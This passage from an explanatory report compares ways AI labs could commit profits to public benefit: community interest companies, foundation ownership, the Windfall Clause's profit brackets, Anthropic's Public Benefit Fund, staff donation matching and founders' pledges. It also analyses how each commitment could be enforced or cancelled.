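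The table uses the invented lab's $10 billion of distributable profit. It leaves out interest on loans, and it assumes that benefit societies and cooperatives may pay 5 per cent on the $50 billion that investors put in.

| Form | Who controls it | Most that outside investors could receive | What happens to the assets on closure | Who enforces the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation (US) | Usually shareholders | $10 billion | Shareholders divide them | Large shareholders |
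| Community interest company (UK) | Shareholders | $3.5 billion | Investors get their money back, and another asset-locked body gets the rest | CIC Regulator |
| Benefit society with an asset lock (UK) | Members | $2.5 billion | Members get their money back, and the rest stays locked | Financial Conduct Authority |
| Cooperative with indivisible reserves (Italy) | Members | $2.5 billion | Members get their money back, and a cooperative fund gets the rest | Government and federations |
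| Purpose trust | Trustees | Nothing with Patagonia's owners, or $9.8 billion if investors held the non-voting shares | Shareholders divide them, and the trust's part follows its terms | Trustees and courts |
| Foundation-owned company (Denmark) | Foundation's board | $7.2 billion on Novo Nordisk's split, or almost $9.1 billion at the limit | Shareholders divide them, and the foundation's part stays with its purpose | Danish Business Authority |
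| GmgV (Germany, proposed) | Members | Nothing | Members get their money back, and another GmgV or the state gets the rest | Cooperative auditors |

### Which forms could pay for a frontier lab?

OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors in March 2026. A benefit society, an Italian-style cooperative or a GmgV could not realistically do this, because all three limit investors to something close to interest. At 5 per cent, $122 billion would cost a lab $6.1 billion a year, and investors would want far more than 5 per cent from a company that might fail. Shareholders accept that risk because they could make many times their money, which these forms do not allow.

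A foundation-owned company or a purpose trust could raise the money, since both let investors own most of the shares. OpenAI and Anthropic have already raised tens of billions of dollars with similar arrangements. But these forms can attract that much money because they barely limit payouts.

The community interest company (CIC) lies in between. Suppose investors thought a CIC had the same prospects as OpenAI, which they valued at $852 billion in March. If they could receive only 35 per cent of the profits, their shares would be worth at most about $298 billion. Raising $122 billion would then take about 41 per cent of the shares, compared with about 14 per cent at OpenAI, which is expensive but not impossible. Investors would probably pay less than this, because they could never sell the company's assets and keep the gain. Weiss also warns that unfamiliar structures can put off investors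 and staff, and OpenAI's investors pressed it to drop a structure that, in its early years, limited them less than a CIC would.

A CIC could also divide its profits between investors and a charity. The 35 per cent limit does not apply to dividends paid to a charity named in the company's articles or approved by the regulator. With separate classes of shares, the hypothetical lab could split a $10 billion dividend into $3.5 billion for investors and $6.5 billion for a charity. The OpenAI Foundation's stake would give it about $2.3 billion of the same dividend.

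No frontier lab has become a CIC, and none is a benefit society or a cooperative. An established lab would find it hard to convert, because its shareholders would have to vote to give up most of their future profits. In 2024–25, 120 ordinary British companies converted to CICs, but a small company with no outside investors has much less to give up. The form would better suit a new lab, or a donor-funded lab that wanted to sell services without letting private investors take most of the profit. Kyutai's new commercial subsidiary does this kind of work, and a British lab could set up a similar one as a CIC for a few million pounds.

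## Can a lab commit its profits by contract or by setting shares aside?

An established lab will struggle to adopt a legal form that limits its shareholders, but it can still commit to giving money away. It can promise part of its future profits in a contract or set aside some of its shares for public purposes. Neither step requires a nonprofit owner. Anthropic doesn't have one, and it has set shares aside. OpenAI Group, in which its foundation already holds a stake, could also take either step.

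### A promise that grows with profits

*The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits, meaning profits that a company could earn only through an AI breakthrough that transformed the economy. The money would benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to any harm the technology had done.

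The clause works like an income tax with several brackets, except that it measures profits as a share of world output. The table shows O'Keefe and colleagues' illustrative rates. The dollar figures assume world output of $118 trillion, the World Bank's figure for 2025 according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

| Annual profit as a share of world output | In dollars | Rate on profit in this bracket |
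|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $118 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $118 billion to $1.18 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.18 trillion to $11.8 trillion | 20% |
| Over 10% | Over $11.8 trillion | 50% |

A lab that made a profit of $2 trillion in one year would owe nothing on the first $118 billion, $10.6 billion on the next $1,062 billion and $164 billion on the last $820 billion. The total would be about $175 billion, or just under 9 per cent of its profit. A lab with a profit of $500 billion would owe only $3.8 billion.

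The brackets also rise as world output grows. If AI doubled world output, the lab with the $2 trillion profit would no longer reach the 20 per cent bracket and would owe about $18 billion. A lab therefore owes much more when its profit is a large share of the world economy than when it earns the same amount in a larger economy.

No AI developer is close to the first threshold. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion, and OpenAI is losing money. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats the clause as a middle way, for use if taxes fail to capture enough of a dominant lab's profits, and as a powerful way for labs to demonstrate their commitment to the common good. But signing is probably weak evidence of commitment, because it costs almost nothing today and an insincere lab could do it just as easily.

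No frontier lab appears to have adopted a windfall clause. OpenAI's old caps on investors' returns came closest because, like a windfall clause, they would have provided money for the mission only after an enormous success.

### How a lab could escape

O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that a company may lawfully make this promise, though they do not present that conclusion as certain. Making the company keep the promise is harder. Courts are often reluctant to enforce a bare promise to make a gift, so the lab would do better to sign a contract under which a named charity gives something in return. The charity could then sue if the lab broke the contract, but it would have to still exist, perhaps decades later, and be able to afford a lawsuit against what might be the richest company in the world.

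A lab could also make its profits look smaller. If the lab with the $2 trillion profit split into two companies that earned $1 trillion each, neither would reach the 20 per cent bracket. Together they would owe less than $18 billion instead of $175 billion. A good contract would add up the profits of all companies under common ownership, but shareholders who supply the lab's computing power, for example, could still overcharge it. A promise based on sales, like Microsoft's revenue share, would be harder to avoid.

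The biggest danger is that the lab renegotiates before it owes anything. Suppose the chance of a $2 trillion profit next year is one in a thousand. The clause then costs shareholders $175 million on average. If the chance rises to one in two, it costs them about $87 billion, and they have a very strong reason to get rid of it. A charity that held the contract could refuse to renegotiate, but it might accept a smaller sum it could spend immediately.

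A lab could cancel a windfall clause before it pays out. The best evidence for this is that OpenAI removed its profit caps before the nonprofit had received any money from them. A windfall clause would be safer if cancelling it triggered a penalty, such as having to give the charity a large block of shares.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic set shares aside shortly before it listed on the stock market in November 2026. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced that 5 per cent of the company's shares would go to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approved. According to Mint, the fund holds 846,840,960 shares, slightly under 5 per cent of the company counting all promised shares. At the listing price of $83, they were worth $70 billion.

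The fund may give to charities or directly to groups of people, such as workers whose jobs AI has disrupted. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. It also intends to keep commercially valuable work, such as safety research and discounts for nonprofits, inside the company. If it does, the fund will mostly pay for things Anthropic would not have bought anyway. That is less certain for some of the OpenAI Foundation's spending.

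Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* that the fund had given nothing away by 21 November. Faisal calls a $200 million programme on AI and jobs the fund's first commitment, but Anthropic described the programme as one the company had already promised.

The board may add another 2 per cent of Anthropic's shares to the fund for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline. The baseline is the $83 listing price, so the first trigger is $124.50, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, a summary of a TechCrunch report. The second trigger depends on how you read the rule. Mint refers to each "successive" rise of 50 per cent, which would put the second trigger 50 per cent above the first, at $186.75. If each step is instead half of the original $83, the second trigger is $166.

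| | Share price | Fund's part of the company | Value of the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing | $83 | 5% | $70 billion |
| First trigger | $124.50 | 7% | $148 billion |
| Second trigger, successive rises | $186.75 | 9% | $285 billion |
| Second trigger, equal steps | $166 | 9% | $253 billion |

These figures assume that the board adds the full 2 per cent each time, that the fund keeps all its shares and that Anthropic issues no others. The two readings differ much more at higher share prices. If the price rose tenfold, successive rises would produce five triggers and raise the fund's stake to 15 per cent, while equal steps would produce 18 triggers and raise it to 41 per cent. Anthropic probably means successive rises, since few investors would knowingly accept equal steps.

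Even 15 per cent would be a generous addition. The OpenAI Foundation's warrant pays nothing until the share price has risen tenfold. But the foundation has a right to its extra shares if the price rises that far, whereas Anthropic's board can decide not to add any.

### Who controls the fund

Faisal reports that Anthropic considers the fund roughly analogous to the OpenAI Foundation, but the two are very different legally. The foundation is a separate charity that owns part of a company, while the fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns entirely. Anthropic has in effect put some of its own shares in a separate account. The shares cost other shareholders nothing until the fund sells them or gives them away.

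Anthropic says it chose this form over a 501(c)(3) charity so that it could switch between different kinds of giving. That is an advantage, because a charity would find it harder to pay large sums directly to people who are not in need. But the fund's shares have no charitable asset lock, and no attorney general supervises them as charitable property.

The sole owner of a limited liability company can normally appoint its managers and rewrite its rules. Unless Anthropic has bound itself in some other way, its board can therefore decide what the fund gives, change the fund's purpose or close it. Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that Anthropic promised in October to publish more about the fund's governance in the following months. The most useful detail to publish would be whether anyone outside the company can stop it from taking the shares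 back.

The board has some protection from investors. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' special share decides the other three. The directors elected by the trust could therefore insist that the fund serve the public, although they also have a duty to shareholders. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says she expects the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

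The fund has no power over Anthropic because it holds Class N stock. Unlike OpenAI's Class N stock, Anthropic's carries almost no votes, so the fund could not stop a dangerous release.

### Gifts from staff and founders

Anthropic also matches its employees' donations. For every $100 worth of shares an employee gives to charity, the company gives another $300 worth if the employee is longer-serving, or $100 worth if they are newer. About half of the employees take part, and Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges employees made before 30 September 2026.

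UA.News reports that TechCrunch estimated staff had pledged about $23 billion and that Anthropic would add $53 billion. That is an average match of 2.3 to one, so roughly two-thirds of the pledged money must come from people who qualify for the higher rate. The company's contribution dilutes all its shareholders. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that a non-cash expense in Anthropic's accounts already gives investors some indication of the cost.

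Employees choose the charities, so the company cannot direct this money as it can the fund's. Many employees favour AI safety research and groups connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the causes where donations do most good. Their donations could bring the safety field more money but make it less independent. A group that evaluates Anthropic's models would find it awkward to publish harsh results if most of its donors worked at Anthropic, even if none of them complained.

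Charities will also have to wait for the money. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Some will then use donor-advised funds, which are accounts from which a donor recommends grants. Donors cannot take the money back, but they can leave it there for years before it goes to charity.

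The founders have promised the most. All seven say they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion in total at the listing price. Each held about 243 million shares in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so each would give away about $16 billion and keep $4 billion. The pledges are not binding, and no charity could sue if a founder changed their mind, gave more slowly or died before giving.

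The founders could keep the promise without losing their power. Mint reports that a founder can sell or give away up to 98 per cent of the shares they held at the listing and still have a say over the founders' special share. A founder could therefore have only about $400 million of stock left and keep the same vote as before.

Sultan and Shah estimate that roughly 20 per cent of Anthropic's shares are set aside for public purposes. About 8 percentage points of that are the founders' pledges, which are the easiest part to cancel. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones did.

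### Profits, shares or pledges

| | When it pays | Who can cancel it | Control over the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | After a year of enormous profit | The lab and the charity that holds the contract, by agreement | None |
| Anthropic's fund | When Anthropic decides to sell or give away the shares | Probably Anthropic, until the shares leave the fund | None |
| Staff matching | After an employee donates | The employee, by not donating | None |
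| Founders' pledges | When each founder chooses | Each founder | The founders keep theirs |

Shares have value long before a lab makes a profit, because investors will pay for profits they expect later. Anthropic's fund could sell $1 billion of stock next year to help people who lose their jobs, whereas a windfall clause would pay nothing until the lab was earning more than $118 billion a year. The fund could also find buyers more easily than the OpenAI Foundation, because Anthropic's ordinary shares now trade on an exchange and Class N shares generally convert into ordinary shares when an unaffiliated buyer purchases them.

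A 5 per cent stake entitles its holder to 5 per cent of every dollar the company pays out to shareholders. At the illustrative rates, a windfall clause takes more than 5 per cent of profits only once they pass about $1.5 trillion a year. A lab could use both, with shares to pay for work in the next few years and a clause in case it comes to dominate the economy.

For a lab with a nonprofit parent, the clause could also restore part of what the parent gave up. If OpenAI Group promised its windfall to the OpenAI Foundation and then made a $2 trillion profit, the foundation would receive $175 billion. Because it owns about 23 per cent of the company, it would bear about $40 billion of the cost, leaving it about $135 billion better off. The other shareholders, who have just spent years getting rid of the caps on their returns, would have to agree.

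The safest commitment is one that a lab or donor has already carried out. In 2025, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who fund the grantmaker Coefficient Giving and invested early in Anthropic, moved their stake in the company into a nonprofit, their spokesperson told The New York Times. They can no longer decide to keep the profits. Anthropic could make its own promise equally hard to reverse by giving the fund's shares to an independent charity, but it would lose its say over how the money was spent.
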